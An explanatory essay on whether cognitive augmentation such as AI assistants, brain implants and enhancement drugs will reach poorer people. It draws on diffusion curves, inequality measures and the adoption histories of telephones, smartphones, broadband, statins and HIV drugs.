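# How access to cognitive augmentation is likely to spread across income groups

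## What is cognitive augmentation, and how is its spread measured?

Cognitive augmentation is any tool, drug or device, used inside or outside the body, that increases what a person can do mentally. Examples range from coffee and pocket calculators to software that writes computer programs on request and electrodes that carry signals from a brain to a machine. Some cost almost nothing, while others require surgery. A long-running question is whether such aids stay with the people who can afford them at first or reach nearly everyone, and how many years that takes.

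In *Smart Policy* (2009), the philosophers Bostrom and Roache define cognitive enhancement as the amplification of the mind's core capacities (perception, attention, understanding, memory, reasoning) through improvements to either the brain or outside tools. Their definition includes schooling, caffeine, e-mail and the World Wide Web. Bostrom and Sandberg use the same definition in *Cognitive Enhancement* and add that computing had by then produced the most dramatic gains. Much of medical ethics uses "enhancement" more narrowly, to mean raising a healthy person above their usual level, and this narrower sense is more useful for studying who pays.

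Three forms of augmentation matter most here. AI assistants answer questions, draft text and explain things, while AI agents carry out whole tasks, such as repairing faulty code, with little supervision. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) read brain signals and turn them into machine commands, and some also stimulate the brain. Their makers are developing them first for people with paralysis. Drugs are the oldest of the three forms. Doctors prescribe stimulants such as Ritalin and modafinil for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and some students take them before exams.

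Bostrom and Roache wrote in 2009 that drugs modestly improved many kinds of thinking, typically by 10 to 20% on some laboratory task, while tools gave enormous gains on narrow tasks. That description of tools doesn't fit general-purpose AI, since one assistant handles writing, mathematics, programming and much else. In *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Cohen expect versatile technologies to spread faster, and with smaller differences between groups, because more kinds of people have a reason to want them.

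### Restoration, enhancement and who pays

Restoration returns a lost function to a patient, while enhancement raises a healthy person above their usual level. The same intervention can be either, depending on its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of ankle surgery, which is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge. Similarly, an implant that lets a paralysed person type restores a function, but the same implant would be an enhancement for an office worker who wants to type faster.

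Whether a device's use is labeled treatment or enhancement affects how much the user pays. Coverage is an insurer's or public health system's decision to pay for a treatment for a defined group of patients. It normally depends on whether the treatment is "medically necessary", and enhancement does not qualify. A patient with coverage pays only the out-of-pocket price, which is what remains after insurance and subsidies, while a healthy buyer of the same device pays the full price.

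The exact line between treatment and enhancement is less clear. Some people would let the medical profession decide, but doctors have a long record of classifying new problems as medical. Others use the normal range of human functioning as the standard, but this makes vaccines look like enhancement, because they raise resistance to disease above normal. In practice, a diagnosis often settles the matter. Insurers ask for one before they pay for cosmetic surgery, and paediatric specialists give growth hormone to children who lack it but discourage its use in children with normal levels. Because a diagnosis lowers what people pay, they have a motive to get one.

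Drug regulation can also make access unequal. Bostrom and Roache observe that licensing rules cover medicines that prevent, detect, cure or mitigate disease, but not drugs that only help healthy people. Every licensed drug with some enhancing effect had begun as a treatment for a specific condition. A healthy person who wants such a drug has to find a sympathetic doctor, which favours people with good information and connections. Even a cheap pill could therefore have an income gradient (higher use in richer groups) that its price does not explain.

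People don't need a diagnosis to open an account with an AI assistant. The user or an employer pays for it, or a company covers the cost of a free basic version.

### The diffusion curve

To compare income groups, researchers plot the share of each group that uses a technology against time. The resulting diffusion curve is usually S-shaped: slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

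p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of the group using the technology at time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The midpoint m is the date at which use reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest. The speed b sets how steeply use rises. With b = 0.5 per year, a group takes about eight years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with b = 1 it takes about four. The adoption lag is how many years later one group reaches a given level of use than another. If two groups have the same ceiling and speed, the lag is the difference between their midpoints.

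Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, brought the logistic curve into economics by fitting it to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed in each district. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went and where it stopped. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained that the three had partly separate causes. Alabama started later than Iowa largely because nobody had yet bred good hybrids for the South. Adoption was also slower there once the seed arrived, because hybrids raised yields by a similar 15 to 20% everywhere, so farmers with low yields gained less by switching. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of corn land in most of the Corn Belt but only about 30 to 60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated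 land.

*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) points out that Griliches gave no theory of why farmers did not all switch at once. Other scholars offered several theories. The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt, into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. The economist Edwin Mansfield derived the curve from word of mouth. If users and non-users meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings one of each together is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population that has adopted. This chance is greatest when half the population has adopted and tiny at the start and end. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, combined this kind of imitation with a steady trickle of people who adopt without prompting from existing users.

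DiMaggio and Cohen set out an account that is more directly useful for income groups. Each person has a highest price they are willing to pay and adopts once the price drops below it. If those limits cluster around an average, and each wave of buyers brings the price down a little further, use follows an S-curve. If the limits fall into separate clumps, the spread can stall after reaching only a small part of the market. Some people may never adopt in this model, whereas everyone eventually does in Mansfield's.

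The formula itself has no term for price or policy. Looking back on his corn study, Griliches described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve changes only with time. To represent a subsidy or a price cut, a modeller has to change K, b or m.

### Two groups and two kinds of gap

Suppose a rich group and a poor group both have a speed of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, but the rich reach their midpoint in year 5 and the poor in year 10. The table gives the share of each group using the technology, first with these values and then with the poor group's ceiling lowered to 60%. The point gap is the rich group's share minus the poor group's, in percentage points. The ratio gap is the rich group's share divided by the poor group's.

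| Year | Rich | Poor, ceiling 100% | Point gap | Ratio gap | Poor, ceiling 60% | Point gap | Ratio gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 16 | 10.1 | 1% | 17 | 16.9 |
| 7.5 | 78% | 22% | 55 | 3.5 | 13% | 64 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 1.1 | 55% | 44 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 60% | 40 | 1.7 |

With a common ceiling, the ratio gap falls throughout, while the point gap grows before it shrinks. Between year 2 and year 7.5, the ratio gap falls by two thirds and the point gap more than triples. Someone who surveyed these groups in those two years could truthfully report that inequality had fallen or that it had grown, depending on which measure they used.

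Americans had almost the same argument about the internet. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, reported in 2002 that internet use was growing by 25% a year among people with family incomes under $15,000 and by 11% a year among those with $75,000 or more. NTIA's *Reductions in Inequality for Computer and Internet Use* also found that inequality was falling, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. Across income groups, the coefficient for internet use at home fell from 0.361 in 1998 to 0.254 in 2001.

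Steven Martin, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, concluded from the same surveys that use might be spreading less quickly among the poor. According to *Figures Don't Lie but, Liars Figure* (2003), a blog's copy of a New York Times report, use rose from 14% to 25% in the poorest families and from 59% to 79% in the richest. The rate among the richest fell from 4.2 to 3.2 times the rate among the poorest, but the difference between the two rates grew from 45 to 54 percentage points. Martin preferred to compare odds, the number of users divided by the number of non-users, which rose by a factor of 2.1 among the poorest and 2.6 among the richest.

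If two groups follow the same logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100%, with one group some years behind, the ratio between their odds stays constant (about 12 in every year of the example above). In Martin's data the ratio rose from about 9 to about 11, so a lag alone doesn't explain the gap. Adoption among the poorest families was rising more slowly, or towards a lower ceiling, and two survey dates are too few to tell which.

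Public health researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor in 43 low- and middle-income countries on child mortality, immunisation, antenatal care and skilled help at birth. For the three kinds of care, the ratio between rich and poor tended to be largest where overall use was low. The gap in percentage points tended to be small where few or nearly all people got the care, and large in between. Some of this is arithmetic. If half a population is rich, half is poor and 90% overall use a service, then at least 80% of the poor must use it, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.25 and the gap cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

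Ratios also depend on whether they compare people who have a service or people who lack it. In Brazil, rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have skilled help at birth, but poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to go without it. Houweling and colleagues don't favor any one measure, but they advise comparing places with similar overall use, where either the ratio or the percentage-point gap is informative. For example, skilled staff attended about 55% of births in both Malawi and Peru, but the gap between rich and poor women was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru.

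### A late start or a low ceiling

The right-hand columns of the table show a different outcome, but an ordinary survey would miss the difference in year 2, when use among the poor is 1.1% with the low ceiling and 1.8% with the full one. By year 15, the gap between rich and poor is 44 percentage points instead of 7, and it never drops below 40 after that.

Early in the spread, a poor group whose use will level off at 60% looks almost the same as one that will reach full use but is a year behind. If the first group reaches its midpoint in year 10 and the second in year 11, their use in year 7.5 is 13% and 15%. By year 15 it is 55% and 88%. Fitting a curve to the first few years of data will not reliably separate these cases, however good the data are. Separating them requires looking at causes: whether the price is still falling, who is eligible for help with it, and whether augmentation is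 worth having for people in the poorer group. In western Nebraska, for example, the use of hybrid corn levelled off at a low level for reasons other than farmers hearing about it late.

Adoption ceilings can also move. Griliches expected them to shift with better hybrids or a better market for corn, so a plateau is not final, and it helps to follow groups over time. In *Measuring the Digital Divide*, Prieger and Hu compared several methods on a large dataset on broadband subscriptions and learned most from duration analysis, which tracks how groups progress along their adoption curves and can identify those for which a divide is widening.

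### Having a tool and using it

All these measures count users, regardless of how they use the technology. NTIA acknowledged that its calculations treated a person who occasionally went online at a library the same as someone with a broadband connection for hours a day. Intensity of use, meaning how much and at what quality people use a technology once they have it, must be measured separately. Counts of farmers who had tried hybrid corn had the same problem. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids ran well ahead of the share of corn land planted with them.

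Intensity of use need not rise with income, even when adoption does. Goldfarb and Prince (2008), in *Internet adoption and usage patterns are different*, used a survey of 18,439 Americans and found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to have adopted the internet by December 2001. Among those who had adopted it, people with lower incomes and less education spent more time online. Either measure alone would have hidden this reversal, and hours alone might have suggested that poorer people were ahead. Goldfarb and Prince examined one possible explanation, that low earners give up less income for each hour of leisure. If so, long hours online would be weak evidence of benefit.

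Quality is harder to observe than time. An analysis on the Internet Society website separates everyday computing, such as browsing, word processing and e-mail, from specialised work such as software development and graphic design. Usage differed substantially between ZIP codes, even within Chicago, while broadband availability varied much less. The range of use is wider with AI. Someone who occasionally asks a free assistant a question and someone who keeps several paid agents working all day would both appear in a survey as users.

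### A temporary lag or a lasting divide

Expectations about how new technologies affect inequality divide roughly as they do in the worked example. Norris (2001), in *Understanding the Digital Divide*, describes optimists who hoped the internet would reduce the old inequalities between the information-rich and the information-poor, and pessimists who believed it would deepen them. DiMaggio and Cohen put the disagreement in terms of curves. Today's gap will close if groups are on the same path and only started at different times or move at different speeds, but the disadvantage may last indefinitely if their trajectories differ fundamentally.

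People who expect a temporary lag point to falling prices, simpler products and, for medical technologies, insurers starting to pay. Those who expect a lasting divide point to monthly costs, skills that only some users have, and the possibility that richer people will have moved on to newer products by the time poorer people get the current ones. Chen, Bracke and Delaruelle (2026), in *The line is drawn, the fate is cast*, studied that last possibility through health check-ups in China, where official registration as urban or rural affects job prospects, welfare and insurance. People with urban registration got every type of check-up earlier. The gap tended to narrow for services that had already spread widely and to widen for those still at an early stage. Where this pattern holds, the adoption curve for any single product looks like a temporary lag, but the better-off group is always ahead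 on newer products.

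## Did earlier household technologies reach the poor?

Nearly every poor household in the United States now has a telephone, and most poor adults have a smartphone. They got both later than other people did, and many still have no broadband at home.

### From telephones to smartphones

In 1920, 35% of American homes had a telephone, according to census figures in the Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service's *2025 Monitoring Report*. Having one was a sign of money, and a 1927 magazine advertisement, reprinted in Click Americana's *Back in the 1920s, people who had home phones*, described families with telephones as "the alert, intelligent, ruling minority of the nation". The share of homes with a telephone fell from 41% in 1930 to 37% in 1940, then rose to 62% in 1950, 78% in 1960 and 90.5% in 1970.

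Telephone figures by income start later than the national figures. Among households with incomes below $10,000 in 1984 dollars (about $31,000 in 2025), 80.0% had a telephone in 1985 and 88.4% in 2007, according to the Benton Institute's *Telephone Penetration by Income Report*. This group passed 90% in 2009, about 39 years after the country as a whole. The lag at 80% was at most 24 years, since the country reached that level in about 1961. The 39-year lag is a rough estimate because the national and low-income figures come from different surveys. The two surveys differed by 1.7 percentage points on overall telephone ownership in 2013, and an error of that size could shorten the lag by several years.

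Electricity spread faster than the telephone. Horrigan (2013), in *Adoption of Information & Communications Technologies in the United States*, reports that 35% of homes had each in 1920. Electricity reached 79% by 1940, and the telephone took another twenty years to reach that level. A likely reason is that electric light is useful no matter who else has it, while a telephone is of little use until friends and shops have one too. A family short of money in the 1930s could also give up its telephone more easily than its lights. Wiring and monthly bills don't explain the difference, because both technologies required them.

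Television spread even faster, from about a tenth of American homes in 1950 to almost nine tenths in 1960. These national averages put some limits on how far the poor can have lagged behind. Even if every home without a television in 1960 had been among the poorest fifth of households, about a third of that group would still have had one. The 1940 figure for electricity is low enough that the entire poorest fifth could have gone without it.

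Smartphones have better data. When Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, first asked about them in 2011, 35% of adults had one. By 2026 the share was 91%, with 80% among adults in households earning under $30,000 and 98% among those in households earning $100,000 or more. A national series in McClain and Bishop (2026), in *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*, makes it possible to look up when the average American had reached the level of the poor:

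- In 2013, 39% of adults with household incomes under $20,000 had a smartphone, which Horrigan compares with 56% of all adults. The national figure had passed 39% a little over a year earlier.
- In 2021, 76% of adults with household incomes under $30,000 had one, according to Vogels (2021), in *Digital divide persists even as Americans with lower incomes make gains*. That was about four years behind.
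- In 2023 their share was 79%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Technology and Home Broadband*, and the lag was about five years. By 2026 it was about seven.

The lag has grown from one year to seven, which suggests that smartphone use among poor adults is levelling off at a lower level, since a late start alone would keep the lag constant. Part of the growth may come from the surveys' fixed $30,000 income cutoff. Prices rose by about a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so the group below the cutoff became poorer in real terms. Pew also switched from telephone interviews to web and postal ones in 2023, which may have affected the results. Money is not the only thing that keeps people from buying a smartphone. In the low-income group, 12% own a simpler mobile phone, and only 78% of Americans aged 65 or over had a smartphone in 2025.

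The gap in internet access between income groups depends heavily on what counts as a connection. According to Pew Research Center's *Internet, Broadband Fact Sheet* (2025), 52% of adults were online in 2000 and 96% in 2025. Among households with incomes under $20,000, the share with any service faster than dial-up rose from 56% in 2016 to 81% in 2024, and the gap between them and households with incomes of $75,000 or more shrank from 38 percentage points to 17. Home broadband is much less equally distributed, and a federal subsidy for it has lapsed.

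| Technology | Poorest group | Richest group | Point gap | Poorest group's lag behind the national average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone, 2025 | 95% | 99% | 3 | at most 24 years at 80% |
| Smartphone, 2026 | 80% | 98% | 18 | about 7 years at 80% |
| Any internet service faster than dial-up, 2024 | 81% | 97% | 17 | about 8 years at 81% |
| Home broadband, 2025 | 54% | 94% | 40 | about 17 years at 54% |

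The income bands differ from row to row. The poor also lag behind the rich by longer than the last column shows, because the national average includes the poor. Still, the smartphone reached 80% of the poor with a much shorter delay than the telephone probably did. But the poorest group has stopped catching up in home broadband, which about 57% had in 2021 and 2023 and 54% had in 2025.

### What set the pace

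A telephone line or broadband cable has to reach each house separately, while one mobile mast serves everyone within range. Poor households switched to mobile service sooner than others. Horrigan reports that the share of American households with a mobile phone and no landline rose from 3% in 2003 to 36% in early 2012, when the share among poor households was 51%. The share of the poorest households with any telephone, including a mobile phone, rose from 86% in 2006 to 95% in 2025. Mobile service probably accounts for much of that rise.

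The form of payment also matters. A family bought a television once and then watched programmes for free. Credit helps with a one-off purchase like this because a shop can spread the price over many months, but it helps much less with a recurring bill. Mobile carriers took a similar approach when they offered upgrades to move customers from basic phones to smartphones, and Horrigan names these offers as one reason poorer people adopted smartphones so readily.

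Broadband customers pay a monthly bill, and the cheapest plans have not always become cheaper. Between early 2010 and the end of 2012, the price of mid-range plans in the US fell by about 10%, from $56.10 to $50.10 a month, and the price of the fastest plans fell from $199.95 to $189.18. Over the same period, the price of the slowest plans rose by 13%, from $29.44 to $33.26. Tracking only the mid-range or fastest plans would have missed the increase that mattered most to poor households.

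Price was only part of the problem. Horrigan summarises an analysis for the government's National Broadband Plan that sorted Americans without home broadband by their reasons. About 8% of the population wanted it but couldn't afford the monthly fee. Another 10% saw no use for the internet and lacked the skills to go online, and 7% were uncomfortable with the technology. Cheaper service would do little for the last two groups unless someone also taught them to use it.

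Many poor households ended up with a smartphone as a cheaper substitute for home broadband. In 2025, 34% of adults with household incomes under $30,000 had a smartphone but no home broadband, compared with 4% of those on $100,000 or more. A 2012 study in Illinois found that people who went online only by smartphone did 16% fewer kinds of things online than people with home broadband, and 22% fewer than people with both. Horrigan attributes this to small screens, slower connections and data caps. *The Myth of Cellphone-only Users* (2026), a post on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs, responds to press reports that young people see a phone as equal to home broadband. It points out that reliance on phones rises as income falls, which doesn't look like a free choice.

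Richer people also tend to own more kinds of equipment. Vogels found that 63% of adults in households earning $100,000 or more had home broadband, a smartphone, a computer and a tablet, while only 23% of those earning under $30,000 had all four. In 2025, half of the richer group were online "almost constantly", compared with 34% of the poorer one. Goldfarb and Prince found the opposite pattern for 2001, but only among people who were already online.

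### Late arrival and light use across countries

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also separates how late a technology arrives from how much people use it, across two centuries. Its data cover 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning machinery (1779) to the internet (1983), including railways, telephones, cars, fertiliser, kidney transplants and personal computers.

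They measure quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of computers, and compare them with the size of a country's economy. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for one technology have much the same shape in every country, but some lie further to the right (a later start) and some lie lower (less use). Leaving out the adjustments for income and for trends in the whole economy, the curve is

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

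where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The height a differs by country and gives the intensity of use, after a small correction for the lag. The values of b and c belong to the technology and are the same everywhere. Comin and Mestieri estimate them from the long records of the United States, Britain and France, with Germany standing in for two technologies.

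The lag affects how sharply the curve bends. Suppose a technology was invented in 1900 and reached one country after a lag of 10 years and another after 40. In 1950, the last term adds c/40 a year to growth in the first country and c/10 in the second, so use grows faster in the second country but also slows more sharply. This difference fades over the following decades, and any remaining distance between the curves reflects intensity. The method therefore fails when the data don't cover the early, bending part of the curve. About 65% of the country-technology pairs gave lags that were both plausible and precise enough to use.

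The average lag across all these cases was 42 years. It was 130 years for spindles, 49 for the telephone, 36 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags shortened everywhere, but most in poorer countries. The fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and 79 years to reach the rest of the world. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years.

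The gap in intensity of use, however, was wider for newer technologies. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 at about 55% of the Western level, and one from 1983 at about 24%. These figures allow for the countries' smaller economies, so the gap isn't simply due to poor countries buying less of everything.

The finding that lags have converged is the firmer of the two. Outside the West, the date of invention accounts for about 41% of the variation in lags but only 11% of the variation in intensity. Intensity also doesn't fall steadily from older technologies to newer ones. The typical country in the sample used cars at about 27% of the Western level, but personal computers at 55% and the internet at 47%. The largest shortfalls are mostly in technologies from the decades around 1900, such as cars, tractors and harvesters. The long-run trend is therefore weak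 evidence that digital technologies are spreading less equally than older ones.

Comin and Mestieri put the two trends into a model of economic growth to see how they affect income. Late adoption lowers a country's income because the country is using older, less productive versions of a technology, and light use lowers it because only a small part of the economy benefits. In the model, the growth that new technology can support rises from 0.2% to 2% a year in 1765 for every country, and only the lags and intensities differ. The modeled income ratio between Western and other countries then grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual ratio grew by a factor of 3.9, from 1.9 to 7.2, so the model reproduces about 75% of the increase.

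Long lags account for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity drive it in the twentieth. In the model, holding intensity at its pre-industrial level leaves the income ratio in 2000 almost the same as in 1820. These results depend on the model and on the assumption that the 25 technologies represent all the others. Comin and Mestieri do not explain why intensity diverged. They checked whether newer technologies needed more capital, for example, and found no link.

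This finding may not apply to rich and poor households within one country, for several reasons. Households don't buy many of the 25 technologies, such as steel furnaces, ships and tractors. A poor family in Chicago lives under the same laws as a rich one, near the same shops and phone masts, and can use computers at a library or at work, whereas a poor country may have none of these to share. The measure of intensity also combines the number of users with the amount each one uses, which household surveys can separate. Finally, the adjustment for income removes part of the difference that a comparison of income groups is meant to measure.

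The American figures resemble the international ones in one respect. Poor Americans waited less time for the smartphone than for the telephone, but they are more likely than richer Americans to have only a phone, without a computer or a fast connection. A model of national economies can't show whether this lowers their income.

### Technologies that stayed expensive

Optimists conclude from this history that useful technologies start out expensive and not very good, then get much cheaper within a decade or two, so the rich get only a head start. One way to test this rule is to look for technologies that stayed exclusive. A good counterexample would have been on sale for at least ten years, and many people would want it. It would not be inherently expensive, which rules out space travel and anything made of gold. It would work much better than the cheap alternatives, so luxury brands and yachts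 don't count. Its price would also be far out of most people's reach. A price of $50,000 clearly qualifies, but $5,000 is doubtful because many families pay more than that for a car. The most worrying counterexample would be one whose benefits compound, as those of education do.

Most of the candidates are expensive because they take up a skilled person's time. Private tutoring is the clearest example, since each hour of it takes an hour of an educated adult's time, and mass production can't reduce that. Housekeepers and personal assistants are similar, though none of these is really a technology. Elective medicine is a mixed case. Dental implants, laser eye surgery and cosmetic operations need specialists and equipment, and insurers often don't pay for them. But many cost thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands, so plenty of middle-income people buy them. IVF costs around $20,000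 in the US for one baby. An AI tutor would remove the labour cost, but a brain implant would still need a surgeon.

Other products are scarce because the seller keeps them scarce. The Bloomberg Terminal, which gives financial traders data, news and messaging, costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, although supplying an extra copy of the data costs very little. The fastest connections to stock exchanges are also expensive. They are a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it, because a cheap version for everyone would leave no trader faster than the rest. Ordinary households have little use for either product, so going without them is not much of a loss.

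A few other technologies have stayed expensive because demand is weak. Companies have cloned pets for about 20 years, and the price has stayed at $50,000 to $100,000 per animal. With so few buyers, they have little reason to build the kind of business that would lower it. Home automation once seemed to be another example, but a remotely controlled plug now costs $5 to $10.

None of these candidates meets all the conditions, which gives the optimistic rule some support. But the conditions exclude everything that is unavoidably expensive, so the rule is only the weaker claim that things get cheap if they can be made cheaply and many people want them. It doesn't cover operations that patients can't afford because the surgeon's time is expensive.

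The price condition, which limits the search to $50,000 luxuries, also excludes home broadband, the clearest American case of a household technology failing to reach the poor. Broadband costs far less than $5,000 a year and has been on sale for more than 25 years. Almost all rich adults have it, but nearly half of the poorest don't.

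## Why did some costly medical technologies become common while others stayed scarce?

A doctor usually decides who may have a medical treatment, and an insurer or government often pays for it. A patient's own money therefore matters less directly than it does for phones and televisions, but poorer people may still get the treatment late or not at all. Two theories from research on health inequality predict how this gap between rich and poor changes over time.

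### Two theories of the gap

In 2000, the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, which holds that richer people take up a new health service first, increasing inequality, and that poorer people catch up once nearly all the rich have it. *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) tested this on births in hospitals and clinics, using 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries. The gap between rich and poor, in percentage points, was widest where about half of all births took place in a health facility. The richest fifth of households was pulling away from everyone else where national use was low, while the main pattern where use was 60% or more was the poorest fifth lagging behind everyone else.

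If the poor simply adopted a technology later than the rich, the percentage-point gap between them would also grow and then shrink, so the surveys are consistent with a late start. They are weaker evidence that the poor always catch up, because each country had only about three surveys and much of the comparison is between different countries.

According to *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, the original hypothesis also predicted that the ratio between rich and poor would rise before it fell. But if the poor simply follow the same path as the rich after a delay, the ratio between their levels of use only falls. The prediction makes more sense for death rates, which can fall among the rich for years before they begin to fall among the poor.

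Governments can also change who gets a new technology first. Peru introduced new vaccines in its most vulnerable regions first (*Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*). The hypothesis applies to services not designed to reach the poor.

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who developed fundamental cause theory in the 1990s, argued that richer people have resources that help against almost any disease: money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections. Once a treatment becomes universal, the same resources help them get the next one early. Chen and colleagues, who drew on this theory in their study of Chinese health check-ups, argued that the gap between rich and poor for each treatment narrows as costs fall, insurance expands and clinics make the treatment routine, but by then a newer treatment has opened another gap.

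The two theories can therefore give the same prediction for any single treatment but different predictions for health inequality as a whole. Suppose a useful new treatment arrives every five years and the poor get each one 15 years after the rich. At any moment the poor are three treatments behind, even though they eventually get every one. If the lag falls to ten years but new treatments start arriving every two and a half years, the poor are four behind. The overall gap narrows only if the lag shrinks faster than the pace of invention rises.

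The evidence is mixed on whether new treatments generally favour the better-off. *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation* (Lleras-Muney and Glied) found that the gap in death rates between more and less educated Americans was larger for diseases with more medical innovation. But *Socioeconomic Differences in the Adoption of New Medical Technologies* (Goldman and Smith, 2005) found no evidence that two classes of blood-pressure drugs had spread faster among the better educated over 25 years.

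The difficulty of using a treatment may explain some of the difference. Goldman and Lakdawalla (2005) argue in *A Theory of Health Disparities and Medical Technology* that because richer patients tend to use the most health care, they also tend to benefit most from anything that makes care more effective or cheaper. The exception is a "simplifying technology", which makes treatment easier to follow and can narrow the gap between richer and poorer patients. A daily blood-pressure pill is simpler in this sense than an implant that needs years of adjustment.

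### Statins

Statins are pills that lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes. The first went on sale in the United States in 1987. Lipitor, the best-selling brand, cost American buyers more than $100 a month before generic copies arrived at the end of 2011. A month of generic statins now costs a few dollars at discount pharmacies. Much of the growth in use came before prices fell that low, which insurance probably made possible. *Trends in Total and Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol among U.S. Adults* reports that the share of American adults taking any cholesterol-lowering drug rose from 1.6% in 1988–1994 to 12.5% in 2007–2008, and statins accounted for most of the increase.

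The best-known evidence that statins first helped the rich comes from Chang and Lauderdale (2009), one of 33 studies that Weiss, Rydland and colleagues (2018) reviewed in *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*. Using American health surveys from 1976 to 2004, Chang and Lauderdale found that richer people originally had higher cholesterol than poorer people, but lower cholesterol once statins were in use. As fundamental cause theory predicts, an effective and expensive drug gave richer people an advantage they had not had before.

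The advantage may not have lasted. *Socioeconomic disparities and life's essential 8*, a review of heart health in the United States, cites a later analysis of the same survey series, covering 1999 to 2018, that found no consistent differences in total cholesterol by income or education. This result fits the inverse equity hypothesis better. But diet and other habits also affect cholesterol, so these surveys can't show exactly who was taking the pills.

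Kypridemos, Bandosz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol*, found that 13.2% of adults in England were taking statins in 2011–12, up from at most 0.5% twenty years earlier. People in deprived areas used them more. Among men aged 55 or over, 47% in the most deprived fifth of areas took a statin, compared with 36% in the most affluent fifth. For women the figures were 34% and 20%. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of statins, the tendency for poorer areas to have lower cholesterol disappeared.

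However, poorer people also have more heart disease, so higher use doesn't necessarily mean that they get enough treatment. *Is the high-risk strategy to prevent cardiovascular disease equitable?* (Wallach-Kildemoes, Diderichsen and colleagues, 2012) accounted for this by following 3.3 million adults in Denmark from 2002 to 2006 who had no record of heart disease, diabetes or statin use at the start. It compared the rate at which each income group started statins with the group's rate of first heart attacks, used as a measure of need. The table shows the results for ages 55 to 64, with the poorest fifth set to 1.

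| Richest fifth compared with poorest fifth | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of starting statins | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| Rate of first heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Statin starts relative to need | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The richest women were slightly less likely to start statins than the poorest, but they had less than a third as many heart attacks. Relative to need, they started statins almost three times as often. Among people aged 40 to 64, statin starts relative to need rose with each step up the five income groups, by 17% for men and 23% for women.

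England could have a similar shortfall. Men in the most deprived areas used statins 1.3 times as much as men in the most affluent areas, but that would still be too little if their need was more than 1.3 times as great. Kypridemos and colleagues did not adjust for need, and they say only that English prescribing might be equitable.

Denmark and England also differed in what patients paid and how doctors identified those at risk. Danes saw their family doctor for free but paid part of the cost of their prescriptions, and the state covered a larger share as their yearly drug spending rose. Danish doctors assessed the risk of people who happened to come in. In England, people aged 60 or over paid nothing for prescriptions, and clinics had an incentive to use a risk score that counts living in a deprived area as a risk factor. Either difference could have helped poorer patients in England. Timing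 could have helped too, because the English data are from several years later, when statins were cheaper and more familiar.

### HIV drugs

The price of antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV, fell much more steeply. In 2000, a year's supply of a standard three-drug combination cost more than $10,000. At the time, Indian law allowed companies to copy a patented molecule if they made it by a different process. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year, about 97% less. Competition among generic manufacturers brought the price down to around $100 by the mid-2010s. In 2023 the Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment in poorer countries, secured a newer and better combination for just under $45 a year.

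Even $350 was far more than most people with HIV in Africa could pay. The Global Fund began work in 2002 and the American programme PEPFAR in 2003, and both bought drugs for patients who paid little or nothing. Their large orders also encouraged manufacturers to expand production, which helped lower prices further. Worldwide, the number of people on treatment rose from under a million in 2000 to more than 31 million in 2024, about three quarters of everyone with HIV.

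Generic competition ended the patent holders' control of the price, and donors covered most of the remaining cost. At $10,000 a year, the same donor budgets would have treated only a small fraction of these patients, and without donors, many would have gone untreated even at $100. Treatment still depends on continued funding. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several countries had to interrupt their services.

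In the United States, the newest combinations are under patent and have list prices above $40,000 a year. Insurers and public programmes pay most of this for most patients. Manufacturing costs explain almost none of the difference between $45 and $40,000.

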